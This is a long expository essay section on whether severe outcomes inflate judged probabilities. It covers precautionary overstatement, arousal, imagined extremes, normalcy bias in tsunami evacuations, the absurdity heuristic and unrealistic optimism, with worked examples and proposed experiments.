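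The argument counts against a simple account in which worse outcomes cause more fear and more fear always raises the estimate, but it is less decisive than it looks because Harris did not measure readers' fear. The link between fear and lack of control comes from research on people's own emotions, and someone reading a story about a farmer may not react the same way. A reader might feel resigned when told that nothing more can be done, but more anxious when told that a worried father is waiting for her answer, especially if the story adds that the fence could also hurt the child.

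Fear may be what leads people to raise an estimate as a precaution, rather than a competing explanation. In Weber's account, people imagine higher values because they fear the consequences of underestimating. Fear would then raise an estimate mainly when someone is going to use it, which is the pattern Harris found. An experiment could test whether fear plays a part by giving everyone the same frightening story and changing only a last sentence about whether the farmer will see the estimate. If the estimates differed but both groups reported the same level of fear, the use of the estimate would be the better explanation. If readers who expected the farmer to see their answer were also more afraid, fear would remain a possible explanation.

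### What the listener takes the number to mean

Whether the engineer is wrong to answer 10% depends on what the dam's owner asked and how he understands her answer. If he asked for a figure that the true rate is unlikely to exceed, 10% is a correct answer and he can use it as a safety margin. If he asked how likely the dam is to fail but knows that her firm always rounds up, he will take it as a warning and may still guess that she believes about 5%. If he takes it for her best estimate, she has misled him, even if she meant well. If she has come to regard 10% as her best estimate herself, she has made an error.

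Overstating a probability as a precaution can lead people to spend too much on protection, even when the danger is real. Suppose three households live below the dam, and each would lose $100,000 if it failed. One can protect itself for $3,000, one for $7,000 and one for $12,000. If the probability of failure is 5%, the expected loss is $5,000, so only the first household should pay. If the engineer announces 9.6%, the expected loss appears to be $9,600, and the second household will also pay, spending $7,000 to avoid an expected loss of $5,000. The other two households do the same as before. Each household already accounts for a flood being far worse than wasted money when it compares the cost of protection with the expected loss, so the engineer doesn't need to raise the probability as a precaution.

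Raising the stated probability as a precaution would help a household that didn't take a 5% chance seriously, but it can harm others. Liefgreen and colleagues make this point about weather warnings, which go to people who act at very different levels of risk. Raising the likelihood of a severe event will benefit some of them and harm others, while an accurate probability lets each person apply their own threshold. Liefgreen and colleagues still defend some adjustment in practice, because forecasts are never perfectly calibrated (events given a 20% chance do not happen exactly 20% of the time) and too mild a warning can be fatal. They conclude that the less confident forecasters are, the more they should adjust.

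That defence is strongest when the forecaster is in effect making the decision. If a red warning triggers an evacuation, she has to weigh a needless evacuation against deaths when she chooses the colour, and she would be negligent to ignore how much worse the deaths would be. The defence is much weaker when she gives a percentage for other people to use in their own calculations, because they cannot know which harms she had in mind or whether she raised or lowered the figure to allow for them.

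To check whether a figure was raised as a precaution, the recipient can ask the forecaster how likely the true rate is to be higher. If the engineer says 9.6% but sees only a one-in-ten chance of a higher rate, she has answered as someone would who considers underestimates nine times as bad as overestimates. A figure slightly above the middle of her range is no cause for suspicion, because her distribution has a long upper tail and even its average of 5% leaves only a 41% chance that the true rate is higher. The check works if she raised her answer but not her range. If imagining the flood has pushed the whole range upwards, as Weber's account allows, the raised figure will be in the middle of it and look like her best guess.

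## Checking whether belief itself has changed

If thinking about the flood has made the engineer believe the dam is more likely to fail, she will answer honestly and still be wrong. Psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen, besides people taking their fear as a clue to likelihood. A severe outcome might excite people, it might be easier to picture, or it might come up too often among the few outcomes they have time to imagine.

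### Mistaking excitement for likelihood

If Vosgerau is right that people mistake the arousal of having something at stake for a sign of likelihood (misattributed arousal), good outcomes should seem more likely than neutral ones, just as bad outcomes do. The effect should also disappear when people can attribute their arousal to something else, such as strong coffee. Under the affect heuristic, by contrast, pleasant and unpleasant feelings move judgments of risk in opposite directions.

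Vosgerau reported four supporting studies. In the first, making people more aroused raised their likelihood judgments. The second traced such higher judgments to misattributed excitement about the stake. The third found the same for desirable and undesirable outcomes, and the fourth looked at soccer fans outside the laboratory. The fan result is hard to interpret on its own because fans of different teams know different things about the teams.

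The failed replications by de Molière and Harris included direct ones, which follow the original procedure, and conceptual ones, which test the same claim in a new way. Their Bayesian meta-analysis favoured no effect, which is stronger evidence than a few non-significant results, since those could just mean that the samples were too small. Harris's own four studies of good outcomes also found no effect. A defender could say that arousal misleads people only about bad outcomes, but would then need to explain why it doesn't mislead them about good ones. Misattributed arousal is the least promising of the proposed routes to a changed belief.

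### How easily a loss comes to mind

Suppose a student has a lottery ticket and someone offers her a different ticket from the same lottery, plus a small bonus for swapping. Both tickets have the same chance of winning. But if she swaps and her old ticket wins, she will feel much worse than if a stranger's ticket wins.

Risen and Gilovich (2007), in *Another look at why people are reluctant to exchange lottery tickets*, found that people judged a ticket more likely to win if its owner had exchanged it than if she had kept it. The more painful a win would be, the more likely people thought it was. Risen and Gilovich argue that people can't help imagining the painful result, and that imagining it makes it seem more likely. This comes close to a severity effect, because the unpleasantness varies while the odds stay the same. It is also hard to explain as precaution. Someone unsure how often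 a dam fails can lean towards the top of her range, but there is no such uncertainty about whether one ticket has better odds than another.

However, the four studies had only 301 participants in total, and Risen and Gilovich were unsure how to describe the result. Improbable Research's *Lottery-ticket fate-tempting in Ithaca* (2010) quotes their answer to whether people really believe that giving up a ticket makes it more likely to win: "Yes and no." A person can know that all tickets have the same odds and still feel that the one she gave away will win. She might report the feeling to an experimenter and the odds to her accountant, so it isn't obvious which is her judged probability.

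Refusing to swap a lottery ticket wouldn't settle whether someone's belief about its odds had changed. In the experiments in *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?*, fewer than half the students agreed to exchange a lottery ticket for another one plus some money, while over 90% agreed to exchange a pen on the same terms. Control conditions ruled out the explanation that students overestimated their own ticket's chances. They also ruled out worry that the old ticket might win for somebody else, which conflicts with Risen and Gilovich's account. *Regret aversion and the reluctance to exchange lottery tickets* reports that more people swapped when their ticket came in a sealed envelope, which prevented them from anticipating regret. People may therefore keep a ticket to avoid regret, whatever they think of its odds.

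*Losses loom more likely than gains* (Bilgin, 2012) applied the same idea to money. People pay more attention to a possible loss than to a possible gain, so they picture it more readily and judge it more likely. Five experiments supported this. Bilgin also asked people how likely they would be to accept a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. In a statistical analysis, imagining the outcomes affected their answers by changing how likely they judged those outcomes to be.

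This is useful evidence that more than the stated number changed, but it has two weaknesses. Comparing losses with gains is as ambiguous here as in Irwin's study. People were also predicting their choices rather than actually choosing, and someone who has just said a loss is likely may say she would turn down the gamble simply to be consistent.

Direct replications of the exchanged-ticket studies and of Bilgin's experiments are hard to find. The nearest substitutes test a related claim from Risen and Gilovich's *Why people are reluctant to tempt fate* (2008), that people expect bad luck to strike those who tempt fate, for example by neglecting a precaution. The proposed cause is again that the bad outcome comes to mind easily. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known experiments, found a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, less than half the original 0.39. An online replication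 found no effect, but the original researchers had worried beforehand that their distracting task would work less well online. *Many Labs 5* (2020) therefore repeated the experiment at several sites, and its pooled result was again compatible with no effect. *Magical thinking in predictions of negative events*, however, reports two successful replications.

These results make a small effect credible, but they concern carelessness rather than severity. A student faces the same embarrassment if the teacher calls on her, whether or not she has done the reading.

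Ease of imagining could explain the orchard results, since a poisoned girl is easier to picture than a sour apple. But a bombed city is also easy to picture, and severity made no detectable difference in the bomber studies. A better experiment would vary vividness and severity separately. Some readers would read one dry sentence saying that the apples are fatal, and others would read a page about the girl's disgusted face when she bites into a sour one. If ease of imagining raises the estimates, they should be higher for the sour apples.

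### Imagining too many disasters

*Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) presents a mathematical model of a similar idea. In the model, people imagine a few outcomes and decide based on those, because nobody has time to consider everything that might happen.

A person deciding whether to play Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver might imagine a few rounds, with death coming up at its true rate of one in six. If she imagined three rounds, she would survive all of them in (5/6)³ = 58% of cases, and might then agree to play. She would have to imagine 51 rounds to refuse at least 99.99% of the time. For a one-in-a-million disaster, she would need to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of thinking of it at least once. Lieder and colleagues conclude that a person with little time does better to imagine extreme outcomes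 more often than they occur. In their model, the chance that an outcome comes to mind is proportional to its probability multiplied by how far its utility is from the average.

Nobandegani, Campoli and Shultz (2018), in *Bringing Order to the Cognitive Fallacy Zoo*, use a simpler rule and treat the result as the probability that people believe:

q ∝ p × |u|

Here p is the true probability of an outcome, |u| is the size of its utility, whether good or bad, and q is the judged probability. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 100%.

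Suppose an accident has a probability of 2% and a utility of −50, and the alternative is a minor nuisance with a probability of 98% and a utility of −1. The accident gets 0.02 × 50 = 1 and the nuisance gets 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so

q(accident) = 1 / (1 + 0.98) ≈ 50%

The simple rule turns a 2% chance into a 50% chance. The largest gap in any of the experiments on severity alone was 8.5 points, and the average in the orchard was about 3, so the rule describes people's answers poorly. Nobandegani and colleagues say in a footnote that it is one of infinitely many possible choices. Their argument requires only that people overestimate an event more when it is more extreme.

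#### What the full model adds

In the model of Lieder and colleagues, q is only how often an outcome comes to mind. To estimate a probability, a person then gives each imagined outcome a weight of 1/|u|, so that the extreme ones, which come up too often, count for less. Suppose she imagines four outcomes and two of them are the accident. Each accident has a weight of 1/50 and each nuisance a weight of 1, so her estimate is

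(2 × 1/50) / (2 × 1/50 + 2 × 1) = 0.04 / 2.04 ≈ 2%

This is the correct answer. But if all four happen to be accidents, she has nothing to weigh them against and will judge the accident certain. Averaging over all possible combinations gives the following estimates for the 2% event.

| Outcomes a person imagines | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 10 | 2.6% |

When Lieder and colleagues fitted the model to data, they estimated that people imagined four outcomes in one set of experiments and ten in another. At those values the average distortion looks modest, but in the model it comes from a few very large overestimates rather than a slight rise in everybody's answer. With four outcomes, about 6.5% of people would imagine only accidents and answer 100%, while the median answer would still be about 2%. Researchers with the individual answers from a severity experiment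 could check this by comparing medians as well as averages.

The correction also works much less well for an event that is already fairly likely. If the accident had a true probability of 50% and the same utilities, the average estimate would be 93% with four imagined outcomes and 85% with ten. Estimates in the orchard didn't rise nearly this much. For the model to produce a rise of three points at 50%, again with four imagined outcomes, the bad outcome could be only about 1.6 times as extreme as the alternative, and poisoning a child is surely more extreme than that. The orchard isn't an entirely fair test, though, because people could see the trees and didn't need to recall or imagine how many were yellow.

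Lieder and colleagues find better support in experiments by Madan and colleagues (2014), in which people learned from experience by repeatedly choosing between doors. One door gave either 40 points or nothing, and another took away either 40 points or nothing, each with equal probability. Afterwards, people overestimated how often they had seen the extreme outcomes compared with zero, and thought of the extreme ones first. Rarity can't explain this, because both outcomes occurred half the time. The model reproduces the direction of the error but exaggerates its size, with estimates of 83% to 90% for the extreme outcomes. Lieder and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model doesn't allow for forgetting.

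People in these experiments also overestimated how often the largest gains occurred, so the effect was not specific to harm. A second experiment added 40 points to every outcome, which made winning nothing the worst result, and people still overestimated how often outcomes at both ends of the range occurred. They seemed to remember outcomes that were extreme relative to the others they had seen. If the severity effect is confined to bad outcomes, as Harris's results with grids suggest, it needs some further explanation.

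Lieder and colleagues also asked people online how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and paid a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy. Among the 78 people who passed the attention checks, the more extreme an event seemed, the more they tended to overestimate it (a rank correlation of .46 across 37 events). They overestimated suicides by 927% and divorces by only 27%. But the more extreme events also tended to be rarer (a correlation of −.67), and people overestimate rare events in general. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on the door experiments to address it.

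If the model is roughly right, a distorted probability can help the person who holds it, because she won't overlook a disaster when she decides for herself. It is a worse guide for the council on the low island, which would multiply the raised figure by the damage and so count severity twice.

### Tests that could separate belief from answer

People in the severity experiments may still have believed the lower number and written down the higher one. Five kinds of experiment could help show whether they did. The table lists what we would expect under the simplest version of each explanation. "Gap" means the difference between estimates for a severe outcome and a mild one.

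| What the experimenter varies | If severity changes belief | If severity changes only the answer | Tests with severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone can still act on the estimate | The gap stays | The gap disappears when nobody can act | Two studies, neither conclusive |
| How precise the evidence is | The gap may shrink, by an amount that depends on the mechanism | The gap shrinks as the range of reasonable answers narrows | Hard to find |
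| Payment for accuracy | The gap stays, unless payment makes people think harder | The gap shrinks or disappears | Hard to find; others have tested desirable outcomes |
| Whether the answer is private | The gap stays | The gap is larger when someone else will use the answer | Hard to find |
| Choices that depend on the belief | The groups choose differently | The groups choose alike | Predicted choices only |

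Harris and colleagues tested the effect of control and found that people gave higher estimates for a severe outcome when someone could still act. This is evidence against an automatic distortion, such as misattributed arousal. It is weaker evidence against belief distortion in general, because on Weber's account people imagine the higher values out of caution and then believe the result. Testing control is therefore more useful for finding out whether people are being cautious than whether their caution has changed their beliefs.

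Varying the precision of the evidence has a similar limit, but it allows an exact prediction. In the dam example, an engineer who thinks underestimates are nine times as bad as overestimates should raise her answer by 5.3 points if she has records of 40 dams, but by only 1.5 points if she has records of 400. Excitement about the flood would be the same in both cases, so misattributed arousal would not explain such a large drop. The experimenter should not state the rate exactly, because participants who read "5%" could copy it down, and the gap would then vanish whichever explanation is right.

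#### Paying people to be right

Paying people for accurate predictions gives them a reason to report what they believe. Mayraz (2013) paid some participants more if the future price of a financial asset was high, and others more if it was low. The first group predicted higher prices, and a large bonus for accuracy did not reduce the difference. Simmons and Massey (2012) found that fans were much more likely than neutral people to predict a win for the fans' favourite team, even when incentives for accuracy were large. Optimism was also strong among people whose answers to follow-up questions strongly suggested that they believed their predictions.

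These experiments show that a preference can affect predictions even when people have good reason to be accurate, but they don't show that severity can. Hope raises predictions of an outcome people want, whereas a severity effect raises predictions of one they fear, and the causes may differ. The frequency study by Lieder and colleagues included dreadful events and paid for accuracy, but everyone could earn the bonus, so there was no unpaid group for comparison.

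If the gap remains when participants are paid for accuracy, that would be good evidence that belief has changed, provided the bonus was large enough for them to care about. A smaller gap would be harder to interpret, because paid participants may think for longer. In the sampling model, someone who imagines ten outcomes instead of four gives a much more accurate estimate, so payment could shrink the gap by correcting a real error in belief rather than by getting people to report what they already believed. Adding a group that gets no bonus but has to think for just as long would help to distinguish these explanations.

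#### Private answers and later choices

To test whether privacy affects the estimates, an experimenter could ask some islanders to estimate the rise in sea level for their own use and others to estimate it for the council. Harris's control studies can't replace this test, because they also changed whether anyone could act. A larger severity effect in the answers to the council would show that some people were trying to influence it. An equal effect would be less informative, because a cautious person may also round up in her private notes to guard against her own mistakes, while knowing that her best guess is lower.

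The most direct test would be to have people act on what they believe in a situation where the harm no longer matters. After reading about the orchard, each participant could choose between two bets with a £5 prize. One pays if a computer picks a yellow cell from the grid, and the other pays if she draws a red counter from a bag with a known share of red ones. The experimenter changes that share until the participant has no preference between the bets. If that happens at 53% red for people who read about poison and at 50% for people who read about sour apples, the two groups believe different things about the grid. The prize is the same for both bets and nobody eats an apple, so participants have no reason to be cautious.

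Ordinary bets would not show whether belief has changed, because someone may back her own team for enjoyment, at odds she knows to be poor. Seybert and Bloomfield describe the evidence that people overestimate the likelihood of desirable events as weak and controversial, but the evidence that people bet more heavily on such events as strong. In their laboratory markets, other traders took these heavier bets as a sign of favourable information and became too optimistic. People who see a frightened neighbour buy flood insurance could make the same mistake and conclude that she knows something about the river.

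### When both happen at once

An experiment that combined these tests might well find that both explanations are partly right. Suppose people put the chance of the three-foot rise at 10% when the island has cliffs, no matter who will see their answer. When the island is low, they tell the council 15%, but in private and with a bonus for accuracy they say 12%. About three of the five extra percentage points would then reflect a change in what people report. The other two would probably reflect a change in what they believe, although some of that increase could still be habitual rounding up. The split could also differ from person to person.

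Nobody can yet say how much of the severity effect reflects a change in belief. Harris and colleagues found the effect in stories where no decision depended on the estimate, which is hard to explain by deliberate exaggeration alone. Liefgreen and colleagues consider their results on weather warnings consistent with asymmetric loss, but say the psychological mechanism still needs testing. The best-supported explanation of how belief itself could change is that people recall or imagine extreme outcomes too often, though most of the evidence comes from experiments with game points or lottery tickets rather than serious harm.

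A high estimate of the probability of a disaster may be insincere, and the severity effect may inflate even a sincere one. If an adviser gives the same number in private, with nothing to gain from exaggerating, that is a reason to trust her honesty. But her belief may still have risen with the stakes. The way to find out is to have someone who doesn't know the event's consequences judge the same evidence.

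## Checking for the opposite error of dismissing extreme catastrophes

An estimate can be too low even after severity has raised it, as in the experiment with the bag of counters. A resident of the low island who has never seen the sea come over the harbour wall might put the chance of the three-foot rise at 2% when the evidence supports 5%. Checking an estimate of a disaster's probability therefore also means looking for reasons it might be too low.

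### Normalcy bias in disaster warnings

Normalcy bias is the tendency to expect things to go on as usual and so to discount signs of disaster. *Human Response to Disasters* (1985), which draws on surveys in four Japanese communities, describes how people treat signs of danger as part of their everyday lives and underestimate the possibility of a disaster. By 1994, psychologists writing in English were using "normalcy bias" to mean underestimating either the probability of a disaster or the disruption it would cause. Only the first is an error in judging probability.

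Much of the evidence comes from studies of people who don't evacuate after a warning. On 30 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula sent a tsunami across the Pacific. People in the Japanese city of Shingu, about 2,800 km away, felt no marked shaking and had to rely on official alerts. Hasegawa and Takabatake (2026), in *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking*, surveyed 283 residents and found that 82% had not evacuated. Ohtomo and Kimura, in *Behavioral decision-making processes in tsunami evacuation following the Kamchatka Peninsula earthquake*, surveyed 1,155 adults who had been within 4 km of the coast in the areas under alert.

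| Alert in force | Evacuated | Deliberately stayed where they were | Took no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunami advisory | 23% | 31% | 46% |
| Tsunami warning (more serious) | 17% | 41% | 41% |

Many of those who took no action said they had thought it would "probably be fine this time", which is consistent with normalcy bias. But a major reason in all three groups was that people thought it safer to stay where they were, and somebody on a hill 3 km inland may well have been right. In Shingu, 54% of those who stayed gave the safety of their location as a reason, and 24% gave work. Among people who believed they were inside the zone that could flood, 31% left, compared with 11% of those who believed they were outside it, as we would expect if many residents were weighing the danger to themselves. Still, more than two-thirds of those who thought they were inside the zone did not leave.

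The wave at Shingu was about half a metre high, whereas the local hazard map assumes a worst case of 14 metres. The people who expected to be fine were right, but their estimates may still have been unreasonable at the time. Neither survey reports how likely people thought a dangerous wave was that morning, so we can't tell from the evacuation rates whether they underestimated the risk.

The same is true of a much lower evacuation rate in Hiroshima Prefecture, where a landslide killed 75 people in 2014. *Can nudges save lives?* reports that a campaign there raised the share of residents who had checked shelters and evacuation routes from 13.2% in 2015 to 57.2% in 2018, but only 0.74% of people evacuated in that year's heavy rain. Residents who had looked up their nearest shelter had hardly dismissed the danger altogether. Some may have doubted that it would reach them that day, and others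 may have been on safe ground.

Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, goes further and argues that the bias is not strong when people face an alert, and that it mostly develops afterwards, when they try to make sense of what happened. This is a fair warning about hindsight. If a family stays at home after a tsunami warning and drowns, investigators look for the flaw in its thinking, but if the wave is half a metre high, the same decision looks sensible. To avoid judging decisions by their outcomes, researchers would have to record people's estimates during many alerts and then count how often a disaster followed.

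#### Disbelief and waiting for confirmation

A person who stays put may also be trying to find out more. Researchers who study warnings usually distinguish between hearing a warning, understanding it, believing it, recognizing that it applies to you, confirming it with others and acting on it. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, review evidence that whether people protect themselves depends on what a warning contains and how it reaches them. A vague warning from a single source can therefore delay people who would have believed a clear one.

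In Shingu, more than half of the evacuees left over an hour after the earthquake. Many of them were acting on official information rather than resisting it, since the tsunami warning came at 09:40, 76 minutes after the earthquake struck at 08:24, and 52% of evacuees said the warning made them leave. Of all those who stayed, 32% had considered leaving. About 20% of those who stayed inside the flood zone said they were gathering information first.

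A widely repeated claim is that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. The Japanese Red Cross Society's *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness* gives a similar figure, 70 to 80%, but for people who are stunned and don't know how to respond. Someone can freeze because she fully believes in the danger. Waiting and freezing can both be fatal when a tsunami is minutes away, but neither shows that a person thought the danger unlikely.

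#### What past experience teaches

Interviews after a flood provide more direct evidence of disbelief. In *Explain the challenges of evacuation in floods*, citizens said they had never seen such a flood and had thought they could save themselves by going up to the roof. Earlier false warnings had added to their disbelief. Managers had also found extensive damage hard to imagine, and some of their departments stayed in their offices and put sandbags beside the broken dam. One manager said that people who saw this might conclude the danger wasn't serious.

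Some of this disbelief could be reasonable. If nine of an agency's last ten warnings were false, a resident has reason to put the chance of a flood after the next warning at about 10%, unless that warning is different. Her disbelief becomes an error when she treats the largest flood she remembers as the largest that can happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and risks from artificial intelligence, argues in a 2008 chapter and its 2006 draft, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, that experience of small hazards seems to set an upper limit on the dangers people take seriously. *Normalcy bias*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the point with the example of people who build on a flood plain after engineers have stopped the regular small floods.

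Experience of a huge disaster can also make lesser ones seem less serious. The tsunami of March 2011 reached 40 metres and was the main cause of about 19,000 deaths in Japan. Keio University's *Measuring the tremors of an earthquake-savvy public* (2016) reports that people there then perceived waves under 10 metres as less risky than before, although such waves can easily kill. This finding concerns perceived risk, so people may have changed their minds about how harmful these waves are rather than how likely they are.

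### The absurdity reaction

A catastrophe that nobody has experienced may also sound ridiculous. The absurdity reaction means giving a claim a low probability because it sounds strange, without weighing the evidence. Yudkowsky described it in a 2007 blog post, "Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias", but accepted that a sense of the absurd is usually useful, since nobody can investigate every odd claim. *Absurdity heuristic*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, calls it a form of "epistemic hygiene" that detects nonsense.

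Yudkowsky argues that this filter works by comparing a claim with how things usually look, so it fails when appearances are a bad guide. Knowledge of the underlying laws should override it. *Seq Rerun Absurdity Heuristic Absurdity Bias* summarizes his example that objects fall, but helium balloons rise. Someone who understood density would predict that the balloon rises, though this would seem absurd to someone who knew only that objects fall. Abstract evidence, such as a well-conducted statistical study, should override the filter too. The filter is also unreliable for the distant future, because everyday appearances change a great deal over fifty years. Yudkowsky adds that this doesn't make everything possible. The 20th century would have astonished people in the 19th, but as far as anyone knows, nothing in it violated the conservation of energy.

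In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky applies similar concerns to the largest disasters. He believes the phrase "end of the world" makes people think of prophecies and films, and that they then stop reasoning as they would about an ordinary danger. He bases this on people he has met, not on an experiment.

#### When strangeness is evidence

A sceptic can reply that strange claims usually are false, so strangeness is a good reason to start from a low probability. Suppose that of every 100 equally strange predictions, only one comes true. Before looking at the details, a careful person should put the next one at 1%. She then finds evidence that would be 20 times as likely if the prediction were true as if it were false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by that ratio:

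1/99 × 20 = 20/99, or a probability of about 17%.

The sceptic was right to start at 1%, but the evidence should raise her estimate. If the evidence had been only twice as likely with the prediction true as with it false, her estimate would have risen to about 2%, and she could have dismissed the prediction for most purposes without being biased. So a low probability for a strange catastrophe doesn't prove an absurdity reaction. It helps to ask the person who gave it what evidence would have changed her mind, and by how much. Someone who can't name any may not have weighed the evidence.

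Yudkowsky also makes the stronger but doubtful claim that over the last few centuries people would have predicted the future better by admitting complete ignorance than by ruling out whatever seemed absurd. Suppose "absurd" means 1% and "complete ignorance" means 50%, and we score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Calling things absurd then does worse than saying 50% only if more than about 15% of the absurd predictions come true. Nobody has a complete list of past predictions to check this against. People remember the mockery of flying machines because flying machines worked, and forget thousands of strange predictions that failed. But the same calculation supports a more modest version of the claim. If 10% of absurd predictions came true, a forecaster would do much better to say 10% than 1%.

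People still find it hard to notice this reaction in themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* describes a man who hears about evolution, finds it absurd that monkeys could turn into humans and refuses to think about it further. Its writer, Scott Alexander, considers the suggestion that other people will challenge such mistakes, but rejects it as giving up. The man would also go unchallenged if everyone around him found the idea equally absurd.

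### Learning about rare events from experience

People tend to give a disaster's small probability too much weight in their choices when they read about it, as prospect theory describes, but too little when they learn about it from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave some participants a written description of two gambles. Others could press buttons to see as many sample outcomes from each gamble as they liked before making one real choice. In one problem, participants chose between a certain loss of 3 units and a 10% chance of losing 32. Roughly a third of those who had read the odds took the gamble, compared with about seven in ten of those who had sampled.

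Participants usually drew about 15 times in total, or about seven times from each option. A person who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster has a 0.9⁷ = 48% chance of never seeing the disaster. Likewise, if a river has a 1% chance of flooding a town each year, someone who has lived there for 50 years has a 0.99⁵⁰ = 61% chance of never having seen a flood. The other 39% of such residents will have seen at least one, which makes floods look at least twice as common as they are. Personal experience is therefore right on average, but it leads most of these residents to think the town is safer than it is.

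Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference between the choices of people who learned from experience and those of people who read the odds. But some of the difference remained even when people had seen the rare event about as often as its probability implied.

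None of this has to be an error of belief. A participant who judges disaster unlikely after seeing seven harmless draws has reasoned sensibly, unless she ignores how little she can learn from seven draws. People who choose as if a rare event won't happen may still overestimate its probability when asked, as the title of Barron and Yechiam (2009) indicates: *The Coexistence of Overestimation and Underweighting of Rare Events and the Contingent Recency Effect*. This is possibly because people choose according to the last few outcomes, which rarely include the disaster, but estimate its frequency from everything they remember. A household without flood insurance may therefore believe that floods are fairly likely.

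These experiments provide little evidence about whether severity raises or lowers judged probabilities. People underweighted rare gains as well as rare losses, and nobody stood to lose more than a small sum.

### The dispute over unrealistic optimism

If people are generally too optimistic, we should expect them to underestimate catastrophes. The best-known evidence for this optimism comes from a method Neil Weinstein introduced in 1980, in which people rate how likely they are to experience an event compared with the average person like them, from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). The average of everyone's risk must be the average risk, so the answers should average zero. For bad events the average is usually negative, and psychologists have taken this as proof of unrealistic optimism.

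Harris and colleagues (2017) argue that three statistical causes would produce the same result in people with no bias.

The scale is too short for accurate answers about a rare outcome to average zero. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. If everyone knew for certain whether they would get it, the 6% who would might circle +3 and the other 94% −1, for an average of 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76. That looks like optimism, although everyone is right. For the answers to average zero, the 6% would need to circle a number almost 16 times as far from zero as the others did, but the scale stops at +3.

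Samples also tend to include too few of the unlucky minority. If a sample of 100 people contained five future patients rather than six, the average would fall to −0.80.

The third cause is that people overestimate how common rare events are, which can make them seem optimistic when compared with others even though they are pessimistic about the event itself. Suppose that a disease affects 5% of people but everybody thinks it affects 15%. Each person also has personal information, such as a family history, that points to the disease in 80% of future patients and 20% of everyone else. People who combine this information correctly with their figure of 15% will put their own risk at 41% if it points to the disease and at 4% if it doesn't. Only 23% of people are in the first group, so the average estimate is 12.8%. That is below the 15% they give for the average person but nearly eight points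 above the true figure.

#### What Studies 1 and 2 found

The two explanations make different predictions about rare good events. Optimists should think themselves more likely than others to experience them. If the statistical explanation is right, people should seem pessimistic, because most of them will not experience a rare event such as marrying a millionaire and will rate their chances accordingly. In Study 1, 102 female students at Cardiff University rated their chances of experiencing 40 events relative to the average female student, on a scale from −5 to +5. They also estimated how many students out of 100 would experience each event and rated how desirable and controllable it was.

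On average, students rated themselves less likely than others to experience bad events (−0.32), the usual sign of optimism, but also less likely to experience good events (−0.46), which is pessimism. For example, they thought themselves less likely than average to contract AIDS (−1.75) and to marry a millionaire (−1.52). They thought themselves more likely than average to experience more common events, such as owning a home (+1.28) and being injured in a road accident (+0.41). The perceived frequency of events explained 58% of the variation between them, while Harris and colleagues detected no effect of desirability. Their figures imply that an increase of one standard deviation in desirability changed the answer by −0.06 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.22 to +0.10. A large optimistic bias would be hard to reconcile with that interval.

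Study 1 can't show that the three statistical causes produced the whole pattern, because egocentrism makes the same predictions, as Harris and colleagues acknowledge. If egocentrism is the cause, students think about how unlikely they are to marry a millionaire and forget that it is equally unlikely for everyone else. But neither explanation involves wishful thinking.

Study 2 removed the statistical problems by giving everyone the same evidence. Students read about a hospital where some beds were contaminated with a virus that killed 75% of those it infected. They looked at a grid in which black squares showed which beds these were, and estimated the chance that a patient would get a contaminated bed. The patient was "you" for half of the students and a student called Sarah for the other half. The grids were 5%, 52% and 95% black.

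The 95 students in the analysis gave themselves a slightly higher risk, whereas optimists should have given themselves a lower one. The difference was about 2.4 points according to the test statistics, with a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 6. Harris and colleagues calculated that the results were 6 to 11 times as likely with no bias as with an optimistic bias, depending on the grid.

This is good evidence that people don't lower a probability merely because the danger is their own. It is weaker evidence about real life, where people have more room to deceive themselves. A driver may think her skill will protect her from accidents, but the patients in the story couldn't use skill to get a clean bed. The experiments on traders and football fans are still evidence that wishes can raise predictions. Harris and colleagues have shown that the standard comparative question can't establish a general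 optimism. Like the comparative questions about fear and anger, that question would also miss an error that everyone makes about a shared danger, such as a flood that covers the whole island.

### When to expect an estimate that is too high or too low

No study has varied all the likely influences together, so the following conditions can suggest where to look for an error but not how large it is.

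| Condition | Favours a higher estimate | Favours a lower estimate | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | People can easily picture the disaster | The disaster is abstract or has no precedent | Some tests of the first, none that separates vividness from severity; the second is conjecture |
| Past experience | A person has lived through one of the rare cases | A person has seen only mild cases or false alarms | Experiments on choices; surveys and interviews about real disasters |
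| Available action | Someone can still use the estimate to prevent harm | Nobody can do anything, so people put the danger out of mind | Two inconclusive tests of the first; the second is conjecture |
| Familiarity | A new danger seems uncontrollable | People are used to a danger and trust themselves to cope | Studies of perceived risk, with mixed results; little on probability |
| Social ridicule | People admire those who raise the alarm | People mock those who raise the alarm | Conjecture in both directions |

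Familiarity with a hazard can raise or lower its perceived risk. Japan's familiarity with earthquakes helped people survive the shaking in 2011, but according to Keio University it also led many to underestimate the danger of the tsunami that followed. In the 2013 survey of 30 hazards, however, new and poorly understood dangers had lower perceived risk.

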